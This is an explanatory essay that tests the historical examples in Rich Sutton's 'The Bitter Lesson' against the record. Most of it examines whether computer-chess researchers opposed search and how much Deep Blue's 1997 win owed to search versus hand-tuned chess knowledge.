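# How accurate are the historical examples in Rich Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson"?

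## What the essay says happened

Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is an essay of about two pages on the history of artificial intelligence (AI). Sutton is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, best known for his work on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. He published the essay on his website on 13 March 2019, and researchers have since cited it hundreds of times. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) published his objections within a week, in *A Better Lesson*. Sutton's essay gives advice on how to do AI research and supports it with four short accounts of what happened in computer chess, computer Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

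Sutton argues that general methods that can use ever more computing power eventually outperform other methods by a large margin. His reason is that the cost of a unit of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, a generalisation of Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip). Most researchers, he says, work as if computing power were fixed, in which case nearly the only way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the problem. But far more computing power becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, and methods that can use it then overtake those that can't. The two such methods he names are search, in which a program tries many possible sequences of moves or interpretations and keeps the best, and learning, in which a program adjusts itself from data or experience.

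### The four histories

Sutton writes that the methods that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on "massive, deep search". According to him, most computer-chess researchers had pursued methods that drew on human understanding of the special structure of chess, and they were dismayed when this simpler approach, with special hardware and software, proved vastly more effective. He says they "were not good losers" and objected that brute force might have won this time, but it was not a general strategy and was not how people played chess.

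Go followed the same pattern some 20 years later. Researchers first put enormous effort into avoiding search by using human knowledge or the game's special features, but all of it "proved irrelevant, or worse" once search worked at scale. Sutton says it also mattered, in Go and in many other games, that programs learned to judge positions by playing against themselves.

Sutton's example from speech recognition is a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. Some entrants used knowledge of words, of phonemes (the basic sounds of a language) and of the human vocal tract. Others used newer statistical methods that did much more computation. These were based on hidden Markov models (HMMs), which treat speech as the output of a sequence of unseen states and assign probabilities to the moves between states and to the sounds each state emits. Sutton says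 that the statistical methods won, and that statistics and computation then came to dominate all of natural language processing. In his account, deep learning has since continued this trend in speech recognition, with even less human knowledge, more computation and huge training sets. He calls the effort to build in human knowledge "a colossal waste of researcher's time".

Sutton covers computer vision in four sentences. He says early methods looked for edges, generalized cylinders (solid shapes swept out along an axis) or SIFT features (numerical descriptions of small image patches, computed by a hand-designed procedure). "But today all this is discarded," he writes. He says modern neural networks use only convolution and certain kinds of invariances, and perform much better.

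The essay has no references and names no program, so a reader who wants to check it must first identify the programs it describes. The 1997 chess program can only be Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov. *Deep Blue* (2001), by its builders Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, reports that it won the six-game match that May by 3.5 to 2.5. The date for Go points to DeepMind's AlphaGo. The dismayed chess researchers are harder to identify because Sutton quotes none of them.

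From the four histories he draws four observations:

1. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
2. This "always helps in the short term", and it satisfies the researcher personally.
3. In the long run it "plateaus and even inhibits further progress".
4. Breakthrough progress eventually comes from "an opposing approach", which scales up computation by search and learning.

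The wording matters because "often" is much easier to satisfy than "always". A plateau can be seen in a graph of a program's results, but showing that knowledge *inhibited* progress requires arguing that the field would have moved faster without it. The word "opposing" also narrows the claim. If the program that made the breakthrough held as much human knowledge as its rivals and simply ran on a faster machine, it won through more computation but not through an opposing approach.

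Sutton also concedes that exploiting knowledge and exploiting computation "need not run counter to each other". He thinks that in practice they do, because time spent on one is not spent on the other, researchers grow attached to their approach, and building in human knowledge tends to complicate a method until it can no longer make good use of more computation. The mere existence of a program that combines deep search with a lot of chess knowledge therefore does not refute him. Neither does hand-written knowledge that made a program stronger, since he predicts such gains in the short term. Knowledge that kept helping after computers became much faster would count against his argument.

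He also concedes that learning "did not play a big role" in 1997. Deep Blue's builders support this: Campbell and colleagues write that they created or tuned the large majority of its features and weights by hand, with automated tools helping in two instances. But the concession weakens his argument, because people had to supply any weights the program did not learn. Finally, he says the change in language processing came "gradually over decades", so the slow spread of statistical methods does not contradict him.

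### How such programs work

In a typical chess position a player has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, put the number of possible 40-move games at about $10^{120}$ and calculated that a machine examining one of them every microsecond would need more than $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move. A practical program therefore looks a few moves ahead, stops, and scores the positions it has reached with an evaluation function, a formula that rates a position without playing it out. Shannon gave one as an illustration. With $\Delta$ for White's number minus Black's, it is:

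$$\text{score} = 200\,\Delta K + 9\,\Delta Q + 5\,\Delta R + 3\,(\Delta B + \Delta N) + \Delta P - 0.5\,(\Delta D + \Delta S + \Delta I) + 0.1\,\Delta M + \dots$$

The letters from $K$ to $P$ count kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. $D$, $S$ and $I$ count three sorts of weak pawn (doubled, backward and isolated), and $M$ is the number of legal moves a side has. Suppose White has an extra rook, Black has an extra knight, and White has one more doubled pawn and four more legal moves than Black. The score is 5 − 3 − 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.9, an advantage for White of nearly two pawns.

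The search then works backwards from such scores. In Shannon's example, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, which makes nine positions to score. Black will choose the reply that is worst for White, so each White move is worth the lowest of its three scores. The lowest scores are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move worth +1. A deeper search alternates between taking the highest and lowest scores in the same way over more moves.

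A faster machine lets this procedure look further ahead, but the numbers in its evaluation function come from human knowledge. The 9 for a queen is chess players' accumulated opinion, and Shannon called the 0.5 and the 0.1 merely his own rough estimates. Calling such a program "search-based" is correct but leaves out the evaluation function.

Learning can set those numbers without relying on anyone's opinion. In learning from examples, the program starts with cases that have known answers, such as speech with a transcript. It produces its own answer, measures the error, adjusts its numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. A neural network is a large formula suited to this method. It consists of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up, and passes the result through a simple curve to the next layer. Deep learning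 is learning with many such layers.

Self-play does away with the recorded answers. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that began with random weights and the rules of the game. For any position, its network produces a list of move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ and a value $v$, which estimates the final result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. (This $v$ is a learned evaluation function; Sutton calls it a value function.) A search guided by the network produces a second set of move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and the program draws its moves for both sides from these. When the game ends with result $z$, training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce

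$$l = (z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

The squared term pulls the network's predictions towards the actual results, the logarithmic term pulls its move probabilities towards those produced by the search, and the remaining term keeps the weights small. A better network improves the search, which then gives the network better targets. In chess, AlphaZero played 44 million training games against itself in nine hours, using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the games. Sutton has this kind of training in mind when he writes that learning, like search, lets researchers use massive computation.

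Convolution reduces the number of weights a network has to learn by applying one small learned filter at every position of an image or board. A 3 × 3 filter has nine weights, and on a Go board the same nine serve all 361 points, where separate filters would need 3,249. This relies on the assumption that a local pattern means much the same thing wherever it appears. Silver and colleagues point out that Go fits the assumption well, since its rules are the same all over the board and depend on which points are adjacent. Chess fits it less well, because a pawn may advance two squares only from its starting rank and a queen can cross the whole board in one move.

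The usual measure of a game program's strength is the Elo scale, which takes its name from the chess master and physicist Arpad Elo. If player A has rating $R_A$ and player B has rating $R_B$, then A's expected score, in the form that Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, gives, is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}} .$$

A win counts 1 and a draw one half, so an expected score of 0.75 may mean three wins and a loss in four games, or two wins and two draws. Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives 0.7597, according to the course notes in the University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024). A lead of 400 points gives about 0.91 by the formula and 0.92 in the official table of the world chess federation, FIDE (2023).

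Only differences between Elo ratings are meaningful, because adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would change no prediction. A 100-point gain may represent quite different amounts of progress in chess and Go. Silver and colleagues note that the many draws in high-level chess tend to compress its Elo scale relative to that of Go. Milvang found that draws made up 22% of chess games where the two players' ratings averaged 1800 and 40% where they averaged 2400.

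### Three kinds of human contribution

Sutton writes of "human knowledge" as if it were one thing, but people put at least three things into these systems. Whether his histories are accurate often depends on which of the three count as human knowledge. Hand-written knowledge is the rules, features or weights that people enter directly, such as a value of 9 for a queen in chess. Human examples are records of what people did, such as expert games or transcribed speech, from which a system learns. Built-in structure is the set of assumptions fixed in a system's design, such as convolution or the symmetry of a Go board.

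Sutton plainly argues against hand-written knowledge, but he is much less clear about training data and built-in structure. He groups the "huge training sets" used in speech recognition with computation and does not mention that people produced the transcripts. He also seems inconsistent about built-in structure. In his paragraph on vision, he presents convolution and invariances as the little that modern networks still need, yet near the end he lists space and symmetries among the things researchers should stop building in. Convolution is itself an assumption about symmetry in space. A defender can reply that it assumes far less than a theory of edges or cylinders does, and that the essay is about the field's overall direction. That reply is reasonable, but it replaces a rule against building in structure with a preference for building in less of it.

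The three categories have awkward borderline cases. Deep Thought, the chess machine from which Deep Blue descended, scored a position as a weighted sum of roughly 100 features, $E(P) = \sum_i a_i F_i(P)$. In 1988 its builders fitted the weights $a_i$ to 868 grandmaster games. They had no correct scores to fit to, so they assumed that the position after the winning grandmaster's move should score higher than the positions after the other legal moves. Where it did not, they adjusted the target scores and solved for the weights that gave the smallest total squared error. Anantharaman, a member of the team, describes similarly tuning a software version of Deep Thought to maximise its agreement with human masters' moves. The builders also fitted whole tables, including one for the value of advancing a pawn, and found in the results well-known chess principles that nobody had written into the program.

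Such a table combines hand-written knowledge, built-in structure and learned values. People decided directly that the program should consider how far a pawn has advanced, so that feature is hand-written knowledge. The decision to add the features up, rather than combine them in some more complicated way, is built-in structure. The numbers in the table were learned from human examples. If one of the builders had typed in the same numbers from his own judgment, they would count as hand-written knowledge, because the label depends on how something got into the program.

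It is harder to say whether the table counts for or against Sutton's argument. It was produced by learning, which he recommends, but it contains what grandmasters already knew, and he wants systems "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

### Two tests

Each of the four histories needs two checks: whether the event happened as Sutton describes it, and whether it supports the observation he draws from it. A history can pass one and fail the other. Deep Blue did beat Kasparov using search on an enormous scale, but the result of a match cannot show that chess knowledge had reached a plateau. Showing that would require knowing how much the program's chess knowledge contributed to its play, and whether adding more had stopped helping. Conversely, a factual error does not always undermine the observation. If it turned out that statistical methods had beaten the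 knowledge-based speech systems some years after the DARPA competition and not in it, Sutton would be wrong about when they won but could still be right that they did.

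## Whether computer-chess researchers opposed search

Sutton says that by 1997 most computer-chess researchers had pursued methods based on human understanding of the game, and that the success of search dismayed them. These researchers published descriptions of their programs, publicly debated the field's direction, and commented on the 1997 match within months, so both claims can be checked. The first is wrong for 1997, though close to true for the 1960s. As for the second, there is little evidence of dismay among people who wrote chess programs, and rather more among other AI researchers.

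### How examining every move won

Shannon's 1950 paper described two ways to search. A Type A program examines every legal move and every reply to a fixed depth. A Type B program examines only the moves that look plausible and uses the time saved to follow them further. Choosing plausible moves takes chess knowledge, so Type B is closer to how people play. In *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, the historian Ensmenger (2011) reports that Shannon much preferred Type B and expected Type A programs to be slow and weak.

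The arithmetic seemed to support Shannon. If every position has 30 legal moves, looking two moves ahead for each side means scoring $30^4$, or 810,000, positions. A program that considers only five moves in each position has to score $5^4$, or 625, to look equally far ahead. If it can score 810,000, it can look more than four moves ahead for each side.

But a selective program has to choose the five moves before it has searched them. If its rules reject moves that give up a queen, it won't find a winning queen sacrifice no matter how much more it searches. According to Marsland and Björnsson's *From MiniMax to Manhattan* (1997), early selective programs often missed good moves in this way and played poorly. In *Silicon Champions of the Game* (1997), the science journalist Peterson likewise writes that programmers found it extremely hard to give a computer enough knowledge to avoid major mistakes.

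Alpha-beta pruning, which researchers knew by 1958, gave Type A programs much of the same saving without the risk. In the earlier example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Suppose the program has worked out that White's first move is worth +1, then finds a reply to the second move that leads to −7. It can skip Black's other two replies, because the second move is worth −7 at best and White will prefer the first. The program loses nothing by skipping them and needs no chess knowledge to do so. Marsland and Björnsson note that, in the best case, alpha-beta visits only about the square root of the number of positions in a full search, so a program can search about twice as deep in the same time. This requires examining the strongest move first, and programmers put a great deal of work into ordering moves.

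Faster machines then favoured Type A. More speed lets either type look further ahead, but it can't recover a good move that a Type B program's rules have discarded. Ensmenger adds that the Type A method was easy to program, worked despite mistakes in the code and ran on almost any computer. Peter Jennings's Microchess (1976) fitted into 1,024 bytes of memory.

Ensmenger describes only a brief period of experiment with alternatives, such as the selective program that Alex Bernstein wrote at IBM in the late 1950s. He writes that researchers "almost completely abandoned" Type B after Chess 4.0, a program by David Slate and Larry Atkin at Northwestern University, won the Association for Computing Machinery's championships in the early 1970s. Elsewhere in the same article he says that search had displaced its rivals by the end of the 1960s, and John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence",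 dated the change to about 1969. All of these dates are more than 20 years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

By 1997 most programs were no longer purely Type A. They followed captures and checks further than quiet moves, and many used the "null move" test, in which the program lets one side pass its turn. If that side still stands so well that its opponent would have avoided the position, the program cuts short its search there. This is selective search, but it relies on the fact that moving is nearly always better than passing, not on a master's sense of which moves look right. Marsland and Björnsson wrote just before the 1997 match that most of the field's effort had gone into search techniques and less into acquiring and using knowledge, which is nearly the reverse of Sutton's description.

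### What researchers thought in 1991

*The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991) presented five researchers' views for a panel at a leading AI conference six years before the match. Several complained that the field did little besides search, and none described it as resisting search. Robert Levinson of the University of California wrote that the standard model, brute-force alpha-beta search with extra depth for forcing moves, had been "so successful that little else has been tried". David Wilkins of the research institute SRI International agreed that brute force dominated competitive chess. He thought that gaining the last few hundred rating points was of little interest to AI and recommended Go as a better subject.

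Jonathan Schaeffer of the University of Alberta was harsher, writing that most current work on chess programs "is engineering, not science". Speed improved results so reliably, he argued, that programmers preferred a short project, such as making the move generator 10% faster, to a long one, such as a program that learns. He also said that no competitive chess program used AI's languages or its methods of representing knowledge, because they were too slow. If that was true in 1991, most people building strong programs can't have been following the knowledge-based approach.

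They could still have believed that search would eventually fail, and Sutton has a point here. Schaeffer expected conventional methods to be inadequate against the world champion in a match "for a long time to come". He thought it was easy to set up positions that a program would not understand even if it ran 1,000 times faster, and he wanted better ways of adding knowledge. Deep Blue won such a match six years later. His colleague Tony Marsland more cautiously predicted that the champion would lose an informal game within a decade and a 12-game match within 25 years. Deep Blue won well within 25 years, though its match lasted six games.

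But researchers could doubt that search would be enough and still work on it. Schaeffer's own checkers program, Chinook, used search strategies that others had developed for chess, according to Peterson. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who was then building the machine that became Deep Blue, told the panel that he wanted to rely less on human experts. Levinson was the only panellist with a working alternative to deep search, and his program, Morph, contained little human knowledge. It looked one move ahead, started without even the values of the pieces, and learned patterns from its own games, which is the kind of learning Sutton recommends.

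The panel had only five members, too few to serve as a survey of the field. The organisers also chose them to promote chess as a subject for AI, so they were probably less content with brute force than the average chess programmer. That makes the panel more useful as evidence. Its members wrote that hardly anybody was building programs around human knowledge, and they were the people most likely to mention such work with approval if most of the field had been doing it.

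### The people who did object

The best-known critic was McCarthy. In a talk printed in *The Fruitfly on the Fly* (McCarthy, 1989), he discussed the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod's remark that chess is the *Drosophila* of AI. Geneticists study this fruit fly because it is cheap and breeds fast, and chess was supposed to serve AI in the same way. McCarthy thought it had failed to do so. He said computer-chess people were mostly "sportsmen and businessmen", and neither group had much reason to publish how its programs worked.

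He repeated the charge in the journal *Science* a month after Kasparov's defeat. Computer chess, McCarthy (1997), in *AI as Sport*, wrote, had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding racing fruit flies: "We would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies." He named three features of human play that programs would need for harder problems:

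- People consider only a few promising moves. Chess programs had given this up, but he thought Go programs could not, with up to 361 moves in a position.
- People reject a move if it resembles one that failed in a similar position. An early Soviet program did this too. The programs of 1997 rejected the same moves millions of times over.
- People divide the board into regions and think about each separately. On a board of 8 by 32 squares, McCarthy argued, people would play almost as well as usual, while existing programs could no longer search deeply.

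He proposed tournaments with severe limits on computation, perhaps one second per move on identical machines, so that better ideas would decide the result.

McCarthy made the objections that Sutton reports, that brute force is not a general strategy and is not how people play. But Sutton wrongly attributes them to computer-chess researchers, whom McCarthy was criticising for embracing search.

A small group did build chess programs around human knowledge. McCarthy names Donald Michie, Ivan Bratko, Alen Shapiro and Wilkins. He also describes a 1968 program by his former student Barbara Liskov, which played simple endgames by checking whether one position was better than another. McCarthy thought chess books teach endgames the same way. Most of this work did not aim at winning tournaments, and McCarthy says that is why the programmer Monty Newborn left it out of his 1996 history of computer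 chess. Levinson noted that recent studies of this kind covered only a small part of the game. Their builders were not competing with Deep Blue.

Hans Berliner of Carnegie Mellon University comes closest to the researcher in Sutton's story. In his 1974 doctoral thesis he used an endgame position to show that programs needed a global strategy. White wins by walking the king round a chain of pawns and attacking from the other side, a plan far too long for the programs of the day to find. Berliner expected a program that looked five single moves ahead to bring its king towards the centre instead. In 1989 McCarthy asked entrants in the world computer championship to try the position, and every program solved it by brute force in three to 20 seconds. McCarthy was not persuaded, because few pieces in the position could move, which let the programs save a great deal of work by storing positions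 they had already scored, and because a person needed only a short chain of reasoning. Still, the position is a small example of Sutton's pattern, since deeper search solved a problem within 15 years that had seemed to demand strategic knowledge.

Berliner did not hold out against search, however. By the mid-1980s he had helped to build Hitech, a chess machine with 64 special-purpose chips.

### What they said in 1997

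After the match, Berliner said almost the opposite of what Sutton attributes to the losing researchers. "Brute force is a practical way of doing things," he told Peterson, and he called the message from chess "profound and widely applicable". He also thought that Deep Blue had played as if it had goals, and that this almost certainly came from something other than depth of search.

Schaeffer, the critic of 1991, and Aske Plaat reported on the match in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (1997). They wrote that the Deep Blue team had won the "holy grail of computer chess" and deserved the congratulations of the whole computer-chess community, and admitted that most of that community had not expected the victory yet. They believed that Kasparov had played the better chess and that six games did not prove the machine superior to the best humans, but they did not complain that it had won by search. They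 wrote that Kasparov, who suggested that IBM had cheated, came across to many observers as a bad loser.

Two other researchers wrote papers before the match for the same workshop as Marsland and Björnsson. Korf (1997), in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, wrote that a victory should count as "a glorious success for AI". He was annoyed that IBM had said Deep Blue did not use AI, since alpha-beta search was one of the field's oldest techniques. DeCoste (1997), in *The Future of Chess-Playing Technologies*, had considerable doubts that brute force would beat Kasparov, because recent experiments suggested that extra depth brought smaller gains beyond about ten single moves. But he called Deep Blue a legitimate example of AI research and in some ways a role model. He hoped for better results mainly from more selective search and machine learning.

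Some researchers were reluctant to give search the credit. In the second half of Seirawan, Simon and Munakata's *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (1997), Herbert Simon, another founder of AI, and Toshinori Munakata argued that Deep Blue had improved since losing to Kasparov in 1996 mainly through chess knowledge, "not brute-force search". The machine had become twice as fast, but they estimated that it still had four or five moves to consider at each point after pruning, so doubling its speed let it look ahead only a fraction of a move further. Grandmasters, meanwhile, had noticed a change in the quality of its play. A defender of Sutton could call this argument special pleading, since Simon had spent decades modelling human thought. Whether that criticism is fair depends on how much chess knowledge Deep Blue contained.

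### How far a defence can go

Sutton's description is more accurate if "computer-chess researchers" means AI researchers in general. McCarthy fits it well and Simon fits it in part. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter also fits. Ensmenger quotes him as saying in 1996 that a machine could bypass deep thinking in chess "the way you can fly without flapping your wings". Ensmenger also cites several critics who thought that computer chess had become a dead end for AI. On this reading, the dismay was real, but it came mostly from observers and had begun long before 1997.

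The other defence is to move Sutton's account back to the 1960s. Marsland and Björnsson confirm that ideas about human thinking inspired the early chess programs, and that brute-force search replaced them as computers grew more powerful. Newborn told Peterson that the clear benefit of faster machines ran counter to what "a lot of people argued a number of years ago". This fits Sutton's general pattern. But if the change came around 1970, chess programmers had turned from knowledge to search long before the 1997 match. Deep Blue's main machine rivals were also search programs. The change was also fairly quick, since by Ensmenger's account researchers dropped the selective approach once Chess 4.0 had beaten it in tournaments.

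Sutton may also be remembering conversations. People are often more gracious in print than in private, and nobody polled the field in 1997. Private complaints could explain the dismay he describes, but they would not change which methods most of these researchers had used in their programs.

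## Search and chess knowledge in Deep Blue

Deep Blue searched far more positions than any earlier chess machine, so Sutton is right that it won with "massive, deep search". But he is wrong to call its approach simpler, because its builders put about 8,000 chess features into the hardware, gave it openings prepared by grandmasters, and spent most of their time between its 1996 loss and its 1997 win working on its chess knowledge. Simon and Munakata therefore had grounds to credit that knowledge with the improvement between the matches, though nobody can now say how much of it the knowledge produced.

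### How the machine searched

The 1997 machine was an IBM supercomputer with 30 processors, each controlling 16 chips that Hsu had designed solely for chess, for a total of 480. One processor searched the first few plies (a ply is one move by one side) and passed the resulting positions to the others, which searched a few plies more. The chips searched the last four or five. According to Campbell and colleagues, each chip examined 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, and the whole machine averaged 126 million a second in searches longer than a minute. It was hard to keep so many chips doing useful work, and the builders estimated that the parallel search was roughly 8% efficient in sharp positions and 12% in quiet ones. At that efficiency, the 480 chips did as much useful work as perhaps 40 to 60 fully used ones.

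In a three-minute search, Deep Blue considered every legal move to an average depth of 12.2 plies, or about six moves by each side, which can fairly be called brute force. It searched forcing lines much deeper, to about 40 plies according to Hsu (1999). Its builders wanted the extra depth because its predecessor, Deep Thought, had lost a correspondence match to Mike Valvo, an international master who had clearly looked further ahead than the machine.

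The method gave a move credit if the search showed it to be much better than every alternative, as when there is only one safe answer to a check. Credit built up along a line of play, separately for each side. When a side's credit rose above 2, the program searched further along that line, by one ply for a credit of 2.5 and two for a credit of 3.25. A single forced move therefore changed little, but a series of them, which is where grandmasters calculate furthest, made the program search deeply.

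Campbell and colleagues found that the selective search typically reduced the full-width depth by two plies. *Deep Blue System Overview* (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, 1995) estimates that each extra ply takes about six times as much searching, so two more would take about 36 times as much. By that estimate, Deep Blue spent nearly all its effort on lines it had singled out rather than on examining every line to the same depth.

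"Brute force" is therefore only partly accurate, but the correction weakens Sutton's argument only slightly. Unlike Type B programs, Deep Blue searched every line to a reasonable minimum depth, and it identified forced moves mainly by searching. Only a few of the credit rules used chess-specific knowledge, such as one for advancing a passed pawn (a pawn that no enemy pawn can block or capture on its way to becoming a queen).

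### The evaluation function

Deep Blue's evaluation function was a sum like Shannon's, but it had thousands of features, while his example had ten. A fast circuit added up the values of the pieces, adjusted for the squares they stood on. A slower one scanned the board one column at a time for pins, trapped pieces, weak pawns, king safety and many other features. Some weights changed as pieces left the board, so an exposed king could count for a lot in the middle of a game and almost nothing near the end. Hsu thought the function was probably more complicated than any in the computer-chess literature. In the 1995 chip design, the evaluation circuits took up two thirds of the area, and the circuit that controlled the search took up the least.

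The figure of 8,000 features overstates the number of separate chess ideas. The chips held 8,096 table entries and 54 other adjustable values. Of the entries, 1,024 gave a value to each type of piece on each square, and many of the rest had separate copies for White and Black. Campbell and colleagues sort them all into 38 groups.

One group, "rooks on files", shows how much detail a single idea could involve. For each file and each player, the chip looked up a value that depended on five things:

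- whether an enemy pawn stood on the file (2 cases);
- what obstructed the rooks, from nothing much to an enemy pawn that another pawn protected (4 cases);
- whether the player had a pawn there too (2 cases);
- whether the player had zero, one or two rooks there that were not behind the player's own pawns (3 cases);
- how close the file was to the centre of the board (4 cases).

That makes $2 \times 4 \times 2 \times 3 \times 4 = 192$ entries for each side. Each entry held a basic value and two multipliers between 0.5 and 2, which were used when the file was next to the enemy king. One multiplier applied if the players had castled on the same side, and the other if they had castled on opposite sides.

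A player's own pawn normally blocks the rook behind it. But if that pawn could capture an enemy pawn, and so leave the file, the chip gave the rook about half the credit it would get on an unblocked file. For example, if two rooks got a credit of 0.40 pawns for being on a certain open file, they would get about 0.20 behind such a pawn.

The team wrote this table by hand after a learning program showed a need for it. The program looked for features of the 1996 machine whose weights would not settle on a clear value, and rooks on files was one of them. Hsu explains in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005) that the usual term for open files matched grandmasters' moves badly, because controlling a file helps little if the rook cannot get into the enemy position. The team then added a distinction between files where the rook can get in and files where it cannot.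 In the other case where an automated tool helped, it showed that the hand-set weights for the pawns sheltering the king were systematically too low, and the team raised them before the match.

### Openings and endgames

Grandmasters also gave Deep Blue its openings. Joel Benjamin, with help from three others, put together a book of about 4,000 positions by hand, and the machine checked every one in overnight runs. The team chose openings that suited the machine and prepared some especially for Kasparov, but none of the Kasparov openings came up in 1997.

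For positions outside this book, Deep Blue used an "extended book". To build it, the team had a program rate the moves that players had tried in roughly the first 30 moves of 700,000 grandmaster games. A move rated higher if many strong players had chosen it, if they had chosen it recently or won with it, or if commentators had praised it. Deep Blue then searched as usual but gave highly rated moves a bonus of up to half a pawn. If one move's bonus was much larger than the others, Deep Blue could play that move without searching. The program calculated these bonuses from human games using a hand-written formula.

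The endgame databases fit Sutton's account better, because computers had worked out the results exhaustively, without human judgment. They covered every position with five or fewer pieces, counting kings and pawns, and some with six. But the databases had little to do with the victory. Campbell and colleagues write that only the fourth game came near an endgame that needed them, and that the chips already held patterns for recognising the possible draws.

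### The second game

Nearly all of these parts mattered in the second game of the 1997 match. Deep Blue, playing White, took its first nine moves from the opening book and played moves 10 to 17 automatically from the extended book. At move 18 it chose a queen move that carried a bonus of 0.17 pawns, and at move 19 it advanced its a-pawn, which carried a bonus of 0.09. Kasparov's reply led to a position outside the extended book, so the bonuses ended.

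For 17 moves, Deep Blue relied entirely on what people had played or recommended. This alone did not set it apart from its rivals because, as Schaeffer and Plaat point out, anyone could buy hundreds of thousands of grandmaster games on CD.

The a-pawn could now capture a black pawn on the next file, so the special case in the rook table applied. Benjamin had suggested the idea behind it. He showed the team that putting rooks on an open file, as beginners' books recommend, often leads only to an exchange of rooks. It can be better to gather them behind a pawn and open the file at the best moment. Hsu told the Computer History Museum that the team added a bonus for having this option, and that the option kept Kasparov on the defensive throughout game 2. Campbell and colleagues write that the feature was "of critical importance" in that game.

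Deep Blue found its most famous move by searching deeper. At move 37 it could win material with its queen, and its early results favoured that move. As it looked further ahead, the queen move scored worse because Kasparov would get good play in return. After about 15 minutes, five times its usual allowance, Deep Blue played a quiet bishop move instead. Kasparov found this so unlike a computer that he suggested a person had intervened. Schaeffer and Plaat explain that the machine could search deeply enough to see everything relevant, but they also admired how well it had weighed material against position, which it did through its evaluation function.

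Kasparov later resigned a game he could have drawn. Deep Blue had allowed him to give check indefinitely because the line was slightly too long for its search to find. A deeper search would have helped there, unlike more knowledge of rooks.

### From the 1996 match to the 1997 match

Deep Blue's builders first focused on speed. Belle, a special-purpose machine from Bell Laboratories, had reached master level in the early 1980s, and Hsu wanted to know what would happen if he built a machine a thousand times faster. In tests where Belle played itself, an extra ply of search had added about 200 rating points, or nearly 100 points for each doubling of speed.

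Hsu and colleagues used this rule to estimate how fast a machine would have to be to match Kasparov. He was about 350 points stronger than Deep Thought when he beat it in 1989, and they added another 200 because he had studied its games. A machine would need to search about three plies deeper to make up those 550 points. Deep Thought searched 700,000 positions a second, so the new machine would have to search about $700{,}000 \times 6^3$, or roughly 150 million.

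At the 1991 panel, Hsu also argued for putting less human judgment into the machine and proposed an almost "knowledge-free" design (Levinson and colleagues). Capable chess experts had revised Deep Thought's evaluation function several times without improving it much, and some of their changes had made the program play worse. Hsu thought they had built in their own prejudices. He wanted people to tell the program only which features mattered, such as isolated pawns, and statistics from databases of good games to decide most of the rest. The design would still have used human features and human examples, but far fewer hand-set weights.

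His argument sounds much like Sutton's, but the machine that beat Kasparov was designed with chess knowledge as a higher priority than speed. The 1996 match was level after four games. Then, by Hsu's account, Kasparov identified the earlier machine's weaknesses and won the last two games easily. Hsu concluded that speed alone "apparently didn't suffice". His first aim for the new chip was to include as much adjustable chess knowledge as possible.

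The number of chips still rose from 216 to 480, and the machine became about twice as fast. But Campbell and colleagues write that they considered the search acceptable, left the code that divided it among the chips largely alone, and spent the "vast majority" of their time designing, testing and tuning the evaluation function. The number of evaluation features rose from about 6,400 to more than 8,000. Hsu estimated that more software work could have made the machine two to four times faster, but the team worked on chess knowledge instead.

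Benjamin played the machine daily and took back moves until he found ways to exploit it, so the team learned of particular mistakes as well as an expert's general opinions. This differed somewhat from what Hsu had warned against in 1991. Hsu also kept some of his earlier division of labour. He wrote that because software could adjust every weight, he needed to know only whether a feature was important, and did not have to play chess well himself.

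Automated methods were not always safer than experts. Hsu recalled that shortly before the match, the team raised all the king-safety values based on the results of a tuning process. Many values reached their upper limit, so the machine could no longer distinguish a very bad king position from an extremely bad one. He blamed this for a strange pawn move in the first game, which Kasparov won.

### How much each change contributed

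Separating the effects of the two changes would have required building two more machines, one with the new speed and the old evaluation function and one with the old speed and the new function, and playing many games with all four. IBM didn't do this. The full 1997 machine played only six games, all against Kasparov, and IBM retired it within months.

The two matches had far too few games to show how much chess knowledge contributed. By the Elo formula, Deep Blue's two points out of six in 1996 correspond to a rating about 120 points below Kasparov's, and its 3.5 out of six in 1997 to one about 60 points above, a gain of 180 points. At 100 points per doubling of speed, the extra speed would account for 100 points and leave 80 for everything else, including chess knowledge. If Kasparov had not resigned the drawn position in game 2 of the 1997 match, the match would have ended 3–3 and the gain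 would have been 120 points, leaving only 20 points instead of 80. The scores of two equally strong machines could also easily differ by a point and a half over six games.

Kasparov had changed as well. His rating had reached a new high, but Schaeffer and Plaat thought he prepared poorly and chose openings he did not know well. They attributed Deep Blue's better play to both its speed and its tuning. They thought the biggest advances were in the evaluation function, though they had only six games to judge from.

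A smaller version, Deep Blue Jr., is a somewhat better comparison because it had 24 chips in both years. Before the 1996 match, it scored 2.5 points in six games against three grandmasters, including two losses to Benjamin. Before the 1997 match, the new version scored three points in four games against two other grandmasters. The new chips were only about a quarter faster, so most of any real improvement probably came from the new evaluation function. But ten games against five different opponents are weak evidence that it improved.

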